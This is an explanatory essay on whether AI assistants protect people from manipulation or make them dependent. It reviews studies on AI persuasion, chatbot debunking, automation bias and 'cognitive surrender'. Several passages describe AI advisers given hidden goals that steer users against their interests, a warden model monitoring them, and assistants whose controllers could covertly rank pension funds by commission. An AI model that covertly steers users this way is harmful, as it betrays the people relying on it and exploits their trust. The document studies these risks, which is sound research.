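# Whether AI assistance makes people harder to manipulate or more dependent on the systems they use

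## The question and the terms it needs

An AI assistant is a system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that a person consults while thinking something through or deciding what to do. People ask assistants whether a photograph is genuine, what a clause in a lease means and where to put their savings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research review prepared with help from over 100 experts, reports that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Using a tool like this to reason, remember or decide better than one could alone is called cognitive augmentation. Written notes and pocket calculators are older tools for this.

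One claim is that AI assistance makes people harder to manipulate, because an assistant can check a claim or point out a missing fact at the moment when someone would otherwise give in. The opposing claim is that it makes people dependent, because people who stop practising judgement get worse at it. They would then be easier to manipulate, both by whoever controls the assistant and by anyone who reaches them when they don't have it.

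AI assistance can make the same person both harder to manipulate and more dependent on the system. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long study of 67 people. Participants judged whether news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed their verdicts with a chatbot that searched the web and argued for the correct answer, and afterwards judged new items alone. With the chatbot, their accuracy rose by 21% on average. On the new items they judged alone, accuracy was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start.

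That is weaker evidence of lasting damage than it sounds, because the researchers also tested people alone before each conversation and found no significant change in those scores. The sample was small, and each test after a conversation contained only four new items. Still, the researchers had first removed every item that their system misjudged, so participants had a nearly ideal tutor, and a month with it produced no measurable gain in spotting fakes unaided.

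### A saver choosing a pension fund

Suppose a saver has to choose a pension fund, and a seller who earns commission wants her to pick a bad one with high fees. The saver has an AI assistant on her phone, which a company controls. Pensions make a useful example because mistakes are expensive and slow to show. If two funds both grow at 5% a year before fees and one takes an extra 1.5 percentage points a year in fees, a lump sum in the expensive fund ends up about 35% smaller after 30 years, and the saver may never realize why.

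An outside manipulator is any person or system, other than the assistant and its controller, that tries to manipulate the user. The seller is one if he tries to manipulate the saver. The controller is whoever can set or change the assistant's aims. In this example the controller is the company, but it could also be a bank that offers the assistant under its own brand, an advertiser who pays for placement, a government or an intruder. An assistant can have several controllers at once, and the saver may know of only one.

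### Reliance, dependence and skill loss

Reliance means acting on the assistant's output. It serves the saver well when the assistant has the fees right. Over-reliance means acting on the output when it is wrong. A common cause is automation bias, the tendency to favor automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them.

A person is dependent on an assistant when they can no longer do a task adequately, or will not attempt it, without the assistant. Skill loss is a decline in a person's unassisted judgement (how well they decide without an assistant) after they have used one. The suspected mechanism is cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to an outside aid. Offloading frees attention for other things but takes away practice.

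Dependence and skill loss can each occur without the other, though people often confuse them. A saver who never learned what a fund fee is depends on her assistant without having lost any skill. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided some months after AI support was introduced. That is skill loss, but a fall of that size does not by itself mean the clinicians could no longer do the job unaided. A saver who can read a fee table but refuses to decide anything without consulting her assistant is also dependent, though a test of skill would not detect it.

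Measuring any of this takes more than one score. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose recording how well the person does alone (call it H), how well the AI does alone (A) and how well the pair does (P). Their amplification index is

(P − max(H, A)) / max(H, A),

which is positive only if the pair beats both of its members. Their drift rate is the change in H between two tests with the AI switched off, divided by the time between them.

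In an invented example, the saver alone picks the better of two funds 60% of the time, the assistant 80%, and the two together 78%. The index is (0.78 − 0.80) / 0.80, or −0.025. By this standard there is no amplification, since she would have done slightly better to let the assistant choose. But she scores 18 points higher with the assistant than alone, and that is the comparison she cares about when facing a seller. Cognitive augmentation in the ordinary sense only requires the pair's score, P, to be higher than her score alone, H. If she scores 54% alone a year later, her drift rate is minus 6 points a year, even if the pair's score has risen.

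Di Santi and Florida also offer a "dependency ratio", A divided by P, which seems less useful. It compares two performance scores, so a saver who checks every answer and one who checks none get the same ratio if they end up equally accurate. They tested their measures only in a computer simulation, so their framework helps in deciding what to measure but is not evidence about what happens to real users.

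### Manipulation and its neighbours

Manipulation influences a person by bypassing or subverting their reasoning, while rational persuasion gives them reasons and evidence they can assess. Someone selling an investment fund manipulates a saver if he plays on her fear of a poor old age until she signs without reading. He would be persuading her rationally if he set out the fund's fees, returns and risks and let her check them.

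He could instead lie about the fee, which is deception, the deliberate planting of a false belief. He could nudge her, which means arranging the setting of the choice without removing any option, for instance by putting his fund at the top of the list with its box already ticked. Or, if he has some hold over her employer, he could coerce her by arranging for her to lose the employer's contributions unless she picks his fund. Coercion openly narrows her options until only one is reasonable. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) treats deception as a special case of manipulation and coercion as something separate. So does *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with finance among its test domains.

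Philosophers disagree about what the tactics people call manipulative have in common. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) sorts most accounts into three families. Some theorists say that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this definition covers little beyond subliminal messages and hypnosis, but if it is broadened to any non-rational influence, it includes dressing up for a job interview. Others say that manipulation is trickery that induces a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an unwarranted fear. This explains Iago's manipulation of Othello but explains nagging less well. A third group says that manipulation is pressure short of coercion, which explains nagging but misses quiet misdirection. Noggle himself proposes that all manipulation induces a mistake, either a faulty state of mind caused by trickery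 or a choice against one's own better judgement caused by pressure.

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. One objection is that guilt trips and nagging seem manipulative but happen openly. Susser and colleagues reply that these are mostly attempts at hidden influence that failed to stay hidden, which is hard to believe when a teenager nags for a phone. Their account fits an AI assistant much better, because a saver may have no way of noticing that her assistant ranks funds by commission, whereas she can hang up on a seller who nags her.

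Susser and colleagues accept nudges that are open and help people decide, such as nutrition labels, but suspect those that work unnoticed through a bias, such as placing healthy food at eye level, of being manipulative. Some defenders of nudging reply that somebody has to decide which food goes at eye level or which fund is listed first, so choosing deliberately cannot be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry responds that passengers in a crowded subway car cannot avoid bumping into one another, but that does not entitle one of them to shove a rival job candidate out of the door. Similarly, a company whose assistant lists funds must put them in some order, but it is still answerable for choosing the order that earns it the most.

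A further difficulty is whether manipulation requires intent. Software that tries many variations and keeps whichever ones hold users' attention may settle on tactics that we would call manipulative in a person, although nobody intended them. Susser and colleagues require intent. Other philosophers drop the requirement, or count such software as manipulative if its designers took too little care. Defining manipulation by how the influence works lets us describe what happened to the saver before deciding who was to blame.

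Manipulation is hardest to identify when the statements are true. The seller might correctly tell the saver that his fund beat the market in three of the last five years, but leave out that it trailed over twenty years and charges triple the usual fee. On the trickery view this is probably manipulation, since he is drawing her attention to what matters less. It also falls short of rational persuasion as Akbulut and colleagues describe it, which requires transparent goals as well as relevant facts. But everyone who argues for something selects facts, and a saver who knows that the seller works on commission can allow for that. She has much less reason to do so when an assistant she believes is on her side gives her the same facts with the same omissions. So whether a selection of facts subverts her reasoning depends partly on what she believes about its source. The problem also affects measurement.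 When Akbulut and colleagues count changed minds, they call what they are measuring "persuasive efficacy" because manipulative and legitimate influence may both have contributed.

They also distinguish two harms. Process harm occurs whenever someone manipulates another person, because the manipulator fails to respect that person's capacity to deliberate. Outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation succeeds and leaves the person worse off. A seller who frightens the saver into a fund that happens to be excellent has caused process harm but not outcome harm.

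Autonomy means governing one's beliefs and actions by reasons and values that are one's own. Susser and colleagues divide it into competency, the ability to think a choice through and act on it, and authenticity, which is recognising one's motives as one's own on reflection. They argue that manipulation damages both, but Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, so a loss of autonomy needs separate evidence. Skill loss threatens competency most directly. Domination is a separate condition, in which a person is subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not anyone uses that power. If the company could redirect the saver's pension by changing one instruction, it dominates her even if it never does so.

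### Three cases to compare

The saver can meet a bad fund in three ways:

- She faces the seller with an honest assistant to consult, meaning one whose controller has set it to serve her interests and hide nothing relevant from her. It may still be mistaken.
- She faces the seller after someone or something has taken the assistant away. Her subscription has lapsed, or he has caught her at the front door with her phone upstairs.
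- There is no seller. The assistant itself steers her towards the bad fund, because its controller profits when she buys it.

The baseline for each is the same saver as she would have been if she had never used an assistant.

A good result with AI assistance does not imply a good result without it. In the study by Rani and colleagues, participants did better with help, but without it they did no better and possibly worse. A researcher who tested them only during the conversations would have seen only the improvement.

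Testing the saver on her own also doesn't predict how she will fare against a dishonest assistant. A retired actuary who has kept all her skills can follow a slanted recommendation because she sees no reason to check it. A novice may come to no harm for years if her assistant stays honest. Noticing that there is something to check protects someone from steering, and that is a different ability from comparing two funds on paper.

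An honest assistant that protects the saver from the seller may even make her easier to steer. It can protect her only if she trusts its word over his, and a controller who later changes the assistant's aims can use that trust. Susser and colleagues point out that people stop noticing a technology once they are used to it, which makes influence through it easier to hide. Bengio and colleagues list growing dependence among the factors that could make AI-generated content more persuasive, but they present this as a future possibility, not a measured effect.

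The inference also fails in the other direction. An experiment in which an assistant with a hidden aim changes people's choices is evidence of what a controller could do, but it gives little indication of how many controllers do it or how often the same assistant would have stopped a seller. A saver who hears from ten crooked sellers for every dishonest change to her assistant is in a very different position from one who never gets a sales call and whose assistant is paid by the fund.

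## How an assistant can protect its user from outside manipulators

The seller in the pension example could have an AI system chat with savers for him, and in text it would probably change more minds than he does. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in all, that compared AI systems with increasingly skilled human persuaders.

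### How persuasive AI systems already are

In the first three experiments, online participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated the position again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of people who had chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic. The strongest human persuaders were debaters, who chose the topics and did an average of eight hours of paid research. In most human groups, the best persuader could win £1,000. The AI systems were still more persuasive than every human group.

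| Human persuaders | Number | Shift towards the position (points) | AI lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After this coaching, the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points. The AI's normal replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters.

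The slower AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect closely, and more closely than the number of accurate claims did. This doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, since slower and shorter messages also give people more time to think of objections. Participants were clearly bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate. A saver can't check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, and she can't rely on a feeling that something is off to choose which ones to check.

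In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for that charity for years. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The researchers measured persuasion and told the AI systems to rely on information, so the numbers don't show how well manipulation works. The participants had also agreed to a long chat with a stranger, which a saver can refuse. Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading does little to protect the saver in the pension case, though, because the seller only needs her to stay convinced until she signs.

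An assistant could step in after its user has come to believe something false, while someone is trying to manipulate her, or before a manipulative message reaches her.

### Supplying counter-evidence

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to correct conspiracy theories with facts had been too general, because two people can believe the same theory for different reasons. Such corrections had a poor reputation among psychologists, many of whom thought believers would ignore contrary evidence because the theories met needs such as certainty or control.

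Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. An AI model condensed this into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then received the participant's reasons and instructions to argue against the theory. The two exchanged three rounds of messages in about eight minutes, and the participant rated the statement again. A control group talked to the AI about something unrelated.

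Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. The researchers followed up with participants in the first experiment ten days and two months after the eight-minute chat and found no significant rebound.

The exact figures published in 2024 should no longer be relied on, because the journal *Science* has since attached an expression of concern to the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error put stray rows into the public dataset. The researchers told the journal that a corrected analysis gave results of the same direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Their data archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand,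 2024), now contains corrected samples of 748 and 1,346 people, and its summary still gives a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The effect looks real and roughly as large as first reported.

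#### Why the dialogues work

An assistant might change minds because people regard a machine as neutral, because it is patient and polite, or because it knows a lot. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tried to separate these explanations by removing one ingredient at a time. Their standard dialogue lowered belief by 10.9 points, measured straight afterwards. The fall was about as large when they:

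- told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds (9.1 points)
- presented the exchange as a debate (11.9)
- told the model to inform people and not to persuade them (11.6)
- had the model write about half as much (13.8).

When the researchers told the model to persuade without facts or reasoned argument, the fall shrank to 3.8 points. In a second experiment, a single tailored message with no conversation produced an estimated 79% of the effect.

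"About as large" is a rough description here, because each comparison in the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points or more, which is over half of the whole effect. Removing the facts made a detectable difference, but smaller contributions from neutrality or politeness could have gone unnoticed.

These results suggest that an assistant can protect the saver even if she doesn't trust it more than the seller. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, by about two points for each step on a seven-step scale, but people whose trust was well below average still changed theirs by 10.7 points. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the dialogues worked even on participants who thought the AI was a human. So the saver doesn't have to see her assistant as an authority, but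 she does have to accept the facts it gives her. Unless she looks them up, she is relying on their accuracy, just as Hackenburg and colleagues' participants relied on the accuracy of what their partners told them.

#### From conspiracy theories to sales pitches

In these experiments, people who believed a conspiracy theory argued with the AI without anyone promoting the theory there to answer it, whereas a seller would have a reply ready. Old conspiracy theories also have many more published rebuttals than a fund launched last month would.

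The same researchers have also tested the method on conspiracy theories about recent events. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (New Atlas) describes two experiments, one in the days after the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life and one shortly after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The 1,514 participants all held conspiratorial beliefs about one of these attacks. Some discussed their theory with a chatbot, some read a sheet of 15 sourced facts, and the rest talked to an AI about cats and dogs. The chatbot could counter the new theories too, although investigators had released little information at the time. It was instructed to admit when the evidence was too thin for a conclusion, and an assistant would be right to do the same when asked about many new funds.

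A person can come to doubt a false claim without improving in discernment, the ability to tell true claims from false ones. Someone who left a conversation doubting everything would count as a success on a scale of conspiracy belief. In 2024 Costello and colleagues found that belief in conspiracy theories not discussed in the conversation also fell by about three points, which could reflect better judgement or only more suspicion. New Atlas likewise reports signs that one conversation made people less receptive to conspiracy theories about later events. Rani and colleagues measured discernment and found a clear gain only while the chatbot was helping. On that evidence, a saver whose assistant has corrected her about one fund may be no better at recognising the next misleading pitch.

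### Warning during a conversation

Counter-evidence may come too late if the saver has already signed. A warning can reach her while she can still walk away.

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings on 120 people, who each made four decisions after discussing them with an AI adviser. The adviser was honest in two of the discussions, and in the other two it had a hidden goal that went against the participant's interests. One group also had a "warden", a second AI model that read the conversation and, after each message from the adviser, either sent the participant a private note or stayed silent. The warden could not block or change anything, and participants could ignore it.

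One of the decisions closely resembled the saver's. Participants chose between three simulated funds with different odds and broker fees, and the dishonest broker wanted them to take a fund that paid the broker well but was not the best one for them. The broker corresponds to the seller in the pension example, and the warden corresponds to the saver's assistant.

Advisers with a hidden goal got the decision they wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. Some participants would presumably have made that decision anyway, so 65.4% overstates the advisers' influence, but this doesn't affect the comparison between the two groups.

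How much the warden helped depended on the decision. It cut the dishonest advisers' success rate by 45 percentage points in the investment task, by 39 when a coding agent asked for access to the participant's files, and by 38 when participants chose a business strategy to present to a board. When participants chose which of two candidates to hire, the reduction was 19 points and not statistically significant. Without a warden, dishonest advisers did about as well in hiring as in the other tasks, so the reduction was smaller because the warden performed worse. Hiring involves weighing one person's strengths against another's, and the warden was poor at telling an honest comparison from an attempt to steer the choice.

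#### The cost of false alarms

The warden made the same mistake with honest advisers. When the adviser had no hidden goal, participants with a warden reached the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often than participants without one. Most of the drop came from the hiring and investment tasks. In hiring, the warden too often treated an ordinary discussion of trade-offs as an attempt to steer the participant. In investment, it reinforced the fears of people who were already nervous about the worst case, and it treated an honest broker's interest in expected returns as a possible sign of manipulation. A young saver who acted on such a warning could spend thirty years in a fund that is too cautious for her.

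Some of the lost "successes" did the user no harm. In the file task, people with a warden usually offered to upload particular files instead of opening a whole folder, which seems sensible. In the strategy task, the warden moved people towards the better choice even when the adviser was honest.

Whether such a warden is worth having depends on how many advisers are dishonest. Call that share *p*. Per 100 conversations of each kind, the warden prevents about 35 bad outcomes with dishonest advisers and causes about 8.6 with honest ones. If every bad outcome costs the same, it does more good than harm when

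35*p* > 8.6(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above roughly 20%. If giving in to a dishonest adviser costs four times as much as a needless change of mind, the threshold drops to about 6%. These thresholds are rough, because the 8.6 points rest on only about 240 decisions with honest advisers. Still, someone who deals almost entirely with honest people could be worse off with this warden switched on all the time. She would do better to turn it on when a stranger wants her money.

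Wachowiak and colleagues also ran more than 16,000 simulated conversations in which language models played the user as well. The warden reduced how often the adviser achieved its hidden goal from 34.7% to 12.3%. A warden no more capable than the simulated user did nearly as well as one as capable as the adviser (13.5% against 10.8%). If this holds for people, a cheap assistant could protect its user from a much stronger system. In the experiment with people, the warden was also weaker than the adviser. But no single simulated user predicted human decisions well, so the small gap between weak and strong wardens needs to be tested with people.

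It is also unclear why the warnings worked. Participants may have responded to the content of the notes, or just become more careful because the warden was monitoring the adviser. They also used the warden for only four conversations. Over months of use, false alarms might lead people to stop reading the notes, or people might start to treat the absence of a note as proof that an adviser is honest.

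### Filtering what reaches the user

Even after a good warning, the saver has to resist the seller on her own. Her assistant could spare her that effort by filtering her incoming messages and news. It would read them before she does, pass some on, summarize others and hold the rest back. If the filter keeps the seller's AI from starting a conversation with her, it doesn't matter how persuasive that AI is.

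In *Project ideas*, a list of possible research on how AI will affect what people believe, Finnveden says people will likely use personal assistants in this way, and that this could be crucial for defending them against persuasion by outsiders. But he warns that some people may ask their assistants to keep them from being persuaded of views they now find reprehensible. Some of those views may be correct, and these people could then never come to accept them. Communities could also press their members to adopt such a filter, even if they gave another reason for it.

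To someone who is wrong, a correction can look like an attempt to manipulate her. Suppose the saver already has her money in the expensive fund, believes it is cheap, and tells her assistant to hold back any attempt to talk her out of it. The filter stops the next crooked seller, but it also stops a letter from a consumer group explaining what the fees are costing her. Similarly, the conspiracy believers in the debunking experiments met the counter-evidence because they had signed up for a study. A believer whose assistant kept out whatever he regarded as propaganda would never have had the conversation.

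An assistant could filter messages by their method of persuasion rather than their conclusions. Finnveden points to a proposal by Tom Davidson for training AI systems to recognize arguments that persuade people whether or not the conclusion is true. Such a system could plausibly catch flattery or a made-up deadline. It would have more difficulty with a rapid stream of specific claims, which seems to be how the AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments persuaded people. The debunking dialogues look much the same, with the model making about 26 factual claims per conversation in the standard version. To allow debunking while blocking a dishonest sales pitch, a filter has to determine which claims are true, and it will sometimes get this wrong.

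A filter's mistakes are also harder to notice than a warden's. After a false warning, the message is still on the screen, so the saver can judge it herself. If a filter wrongly blocks the consumer group's message, she may never learn that the group wrote to her. Finnveden adds that the problem may not correct itself, since people whose judgement has become bad enough may no longer see any reason to switch to something better. He also thinks that being right has helped people gain influence in the past. If AI systems made all their decisions, people could lose much less by keeping false beliefs.

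People have always filtered what they hear. They pick newspapers, avoid certain relatives and block phone numbers, and most of them still change their minds now and then. An unwelcome fact can still reach them in a colleague's email or a headline, whereas an assistant that understands what it reads could block that fact in any wording and on any channel the user lets it manage. How much this matters depends on how many people would ask for such a filter and keep it on for years. Finnveden argues that this could happen but doesn't estimate how often. Users could just as easily ask for opposing views, as a saver might by requesting the best case against her own fund every January.

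The filter that blocks the consumer group's letter also shows that obeying the user can conflict with being honest with her. An honest assistant would have to refuse her instruction, or at least tell her that it was withholding something she would want to know.

### When the protection holds

Counter-evidence and warnings have both protected people in experiments where the assistant was present, honest and competent. The experiments met those conditions unusually well. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a news summary of the 2024 debunking paper, reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's checked claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false. Accuracy varied much more in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. An everyday assistant answering questions about an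 obscure fund could fall anywhere in that range, and the saver would have little idea how accurate it was.

Honesty matters because the same kind of dialogue can also raise belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found this in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), though a corrective conversation afterwards reversed the effect. The saver could get such a correction only if she has another source and still thinks to ask it.

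The assistant may not always need to be present to protect its user. Wachowiak and colleagues measured decisions only while the warden was running, but people whom GPT-4 Turbo had talked out of a conspiracy theory still believed it less two months later, with no further help. A saver who has learned from her assistant how much a 1.5-point fee reduces her savings over thirty years may well remember it if a seller approaches her when she doesn't have her phone. But if he talks about guaranteed returns instead, she will have to recognize the manipulation by herself.

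## Why people follow an assistant when it is wrong

Suppose the saver asks her assistant which of two funds charges less, and it names the wrong one because it misread a fee table, not because anyone tampered with it. Whether she catches the mistake depends on whether she had a view of her own before she asked, how convincing the answer sounds, how much effort it would take to check, and whether she ever finds out when the assistant is wrong.

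In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias among people using automated cockpit aids. Pilots sometimes missed a problem because the system had not flagged it, which is an error of omission. They also sometimes followed a wrong instruction even though their other instruments contradicted it. This is an error of commission, as is acting on a chatbot's wrong answer.

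Researchers have also worried about people who ignore good automation. For example, a saver who dismisses a correct warning about fees loses money. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1997 typology that called relying too much on automation "misuse" and relying too little on it "disuse".

### Measuring appropriate reliance

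Counting how often people agree with an assistant doesn't show whether they rely on it too much. Someone who agrees 90% of the time might have reached the same answers alone, might be following blindly, or might be rejecting exactly the 10% that are wrong. To tell these apart, researchers ask for an answer, show the advice, and then ask for a final answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the two standard measures, which only count cases where the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right:

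- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to correct advice / (switches to correct advice + refusals of correct advice)
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = refusals of wrong advice / (refusals of wrong advice + switches to wrong advice)

In an invented example, the saver starts out wrong on 30 questions where her assistant is right, and she switches to the right answer on 27 of them, so her RAIR is 90%. On another 10 questions, she starts out right and the assistant is wrong. She keeps her own answer on 3 of them, so her RSR is 30%. She ends up with 20 more right answers than she started with, even though she gave up 7 of the 10 she had right when the assistant was wrong.

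Either measure can mislead on its own, because a person who follows all advice has a perfect RAIR and an RSR of zero. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised RAIR and lowered RSR, though both estimates were imprecise. Those explanations seem to have made people more likely to follow advice but no better at telling good advice from bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found mixed results for attempts to improve reliance, with seven positive, five negative and six showing no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, like the saver.

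### How often people follow faulty answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people in all. They adapted seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

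Participants could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not. The people with the chatbot opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

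The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. Participants without a chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right, compared with 31.5% for participants whose chatbot was set to be wrong. People opened the chat on only about half of those puzzles, so if an unopened chat made no difference, the wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by roughly 27 percentage points where they did open it. When the chatbot was set to be right, accuracy rose to 71.0%.

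Access to the chatbot also raised participants' average confidence from 65% to 77%, though about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts the AI's answer with little scrutiny. They contrast it with offloading, which they define more narrowly than usual as handing over part of the work while still judging the result. Across the three experiments, people who opened the chat and got a wrong answer followed it 73.2% of the time, and Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender. But that would include a participant who worked on the bat-and-ball puzzle, arrived at the wrong answer of 10 cents, and then saw the chatbot agree. The experiments therefore show that wrong advice led to wrong answers, but are weaker evidence that people had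 stopped thinking.

In the first experiment, each standard deviation of extra trust in AI multiplied the odds of following a faulty answer by about 3.5. Each standard deviation of higher score on a two-minute reasoning test cut those odds by about three quarters. People who enjoy effortful thinking opened the chat less often, but once they opened it, they were not reliably better at rejecting bad advice.

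### Answering without a view of one's own

Someone who already has an answer can compare it with the advice. In older experiments with human advisers, people gave advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way towards it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, contrast this with what happened when they gave people access to an AI.

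Across five experiments, researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that online text rarely mentions, so the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 3%. A July news report, *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026), presents these figures alongside a fall in accuracy from 27% to 9% and a rise in confidence from 30% to 76%. All of these figures are in the paper, but they come from different sets of participants. The accuracy figures pool the groups who had no money at stake, and the confidence figures come from a single experiment in which people without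 AI declined only 17% of the questions. The 44% is also the highest of the five rates for people without AI. But when people had AI and no money at stake, they declined no more than 6% of the questions in any of the experiments.

People with access to the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up correct answers that they knew or could have worked out.

In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering paid only if they were more likely than not to be right. In the last experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, people playing for money declined 7% of the questions and got 14% right, losing an average of 6.5 cents per question. People without AI declined 39%, got 27% right and lost less than a cent per question.

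Following the model's advice may have been sensible delegation, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it cannot have been, because the advice was bad. Participants had no way of knowing that the model was nearly always wrong. Several leading models that the researchers tried often answered all but the hardest question correctly, so it wasn't foolish to expect a chatbot to know such things. The experiments do show that people became far less willing to decline to answer once an answer was available, even though it was usually wrong. Similarly, a saver who would have admitted that she didn't understand two funds well enough to choose might choose confidently once her assistant had named one. The researchers didn't test advice that was usually correct, so we don't know whether it would have as strong an effect.

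Having a view beforehand helps only if the person has some confidence in it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that the less sure people were of their first answer, the more easily an AI adviser changed their minds. A first view can also make people careless. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people scrutinize an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion.

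### Why a wrong answer sounds right

Confidence is an unreliable cue even with human advisers, who may hesitate when they are guessing. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, from the University of Milano-Bicocca, illustrates this with an investor advised by a show-off who is always certain and a cautious friend who is usually right. In the experiments it summarizes, people took too little account of what their advisers were like, so they gained less from advice than they could have.

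Language models make the problem worse because their tone is a poor guide to whether they are right. Ibrahim and colleagues note that citations, neat structure and assertive phrasing make a reply look expert, and that models present fabrications as fluently as facts. If the saver's assistant misreads a fee table, its answer will probably read much like its correct ones.

Asking an assistant to explain its answer may not help people catch its mistakes. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with an AI more, whether or not it was correct. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people correctly overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could be due to chance. People do seem to rely less on answers that express uncertainty, according to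 *Is That Clear?* (2026). But this helps only if models express uncertainty when they are likely to be wrong, and current models can't do that reliably.

Jones and colleagues found that an AI adviser changed far more minds when it discussed a question than when it only stated an answer, and that flattery was the tactic most associated with changing minds. Participants also followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83% against 65%).

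### What checking costs

In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they checked its output at least some of the time. "At least some of the time" could mean every important answer or one answer in fifty, and people may overstate how often they check.

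Studies that observe behavior are less reassuring. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites one in which people answering medical questions checked facts significantly less when they had access to AI. In another study it cites, people researching products with an AI search tool tended to accept its first answer, even on tasks where it was often wrong.

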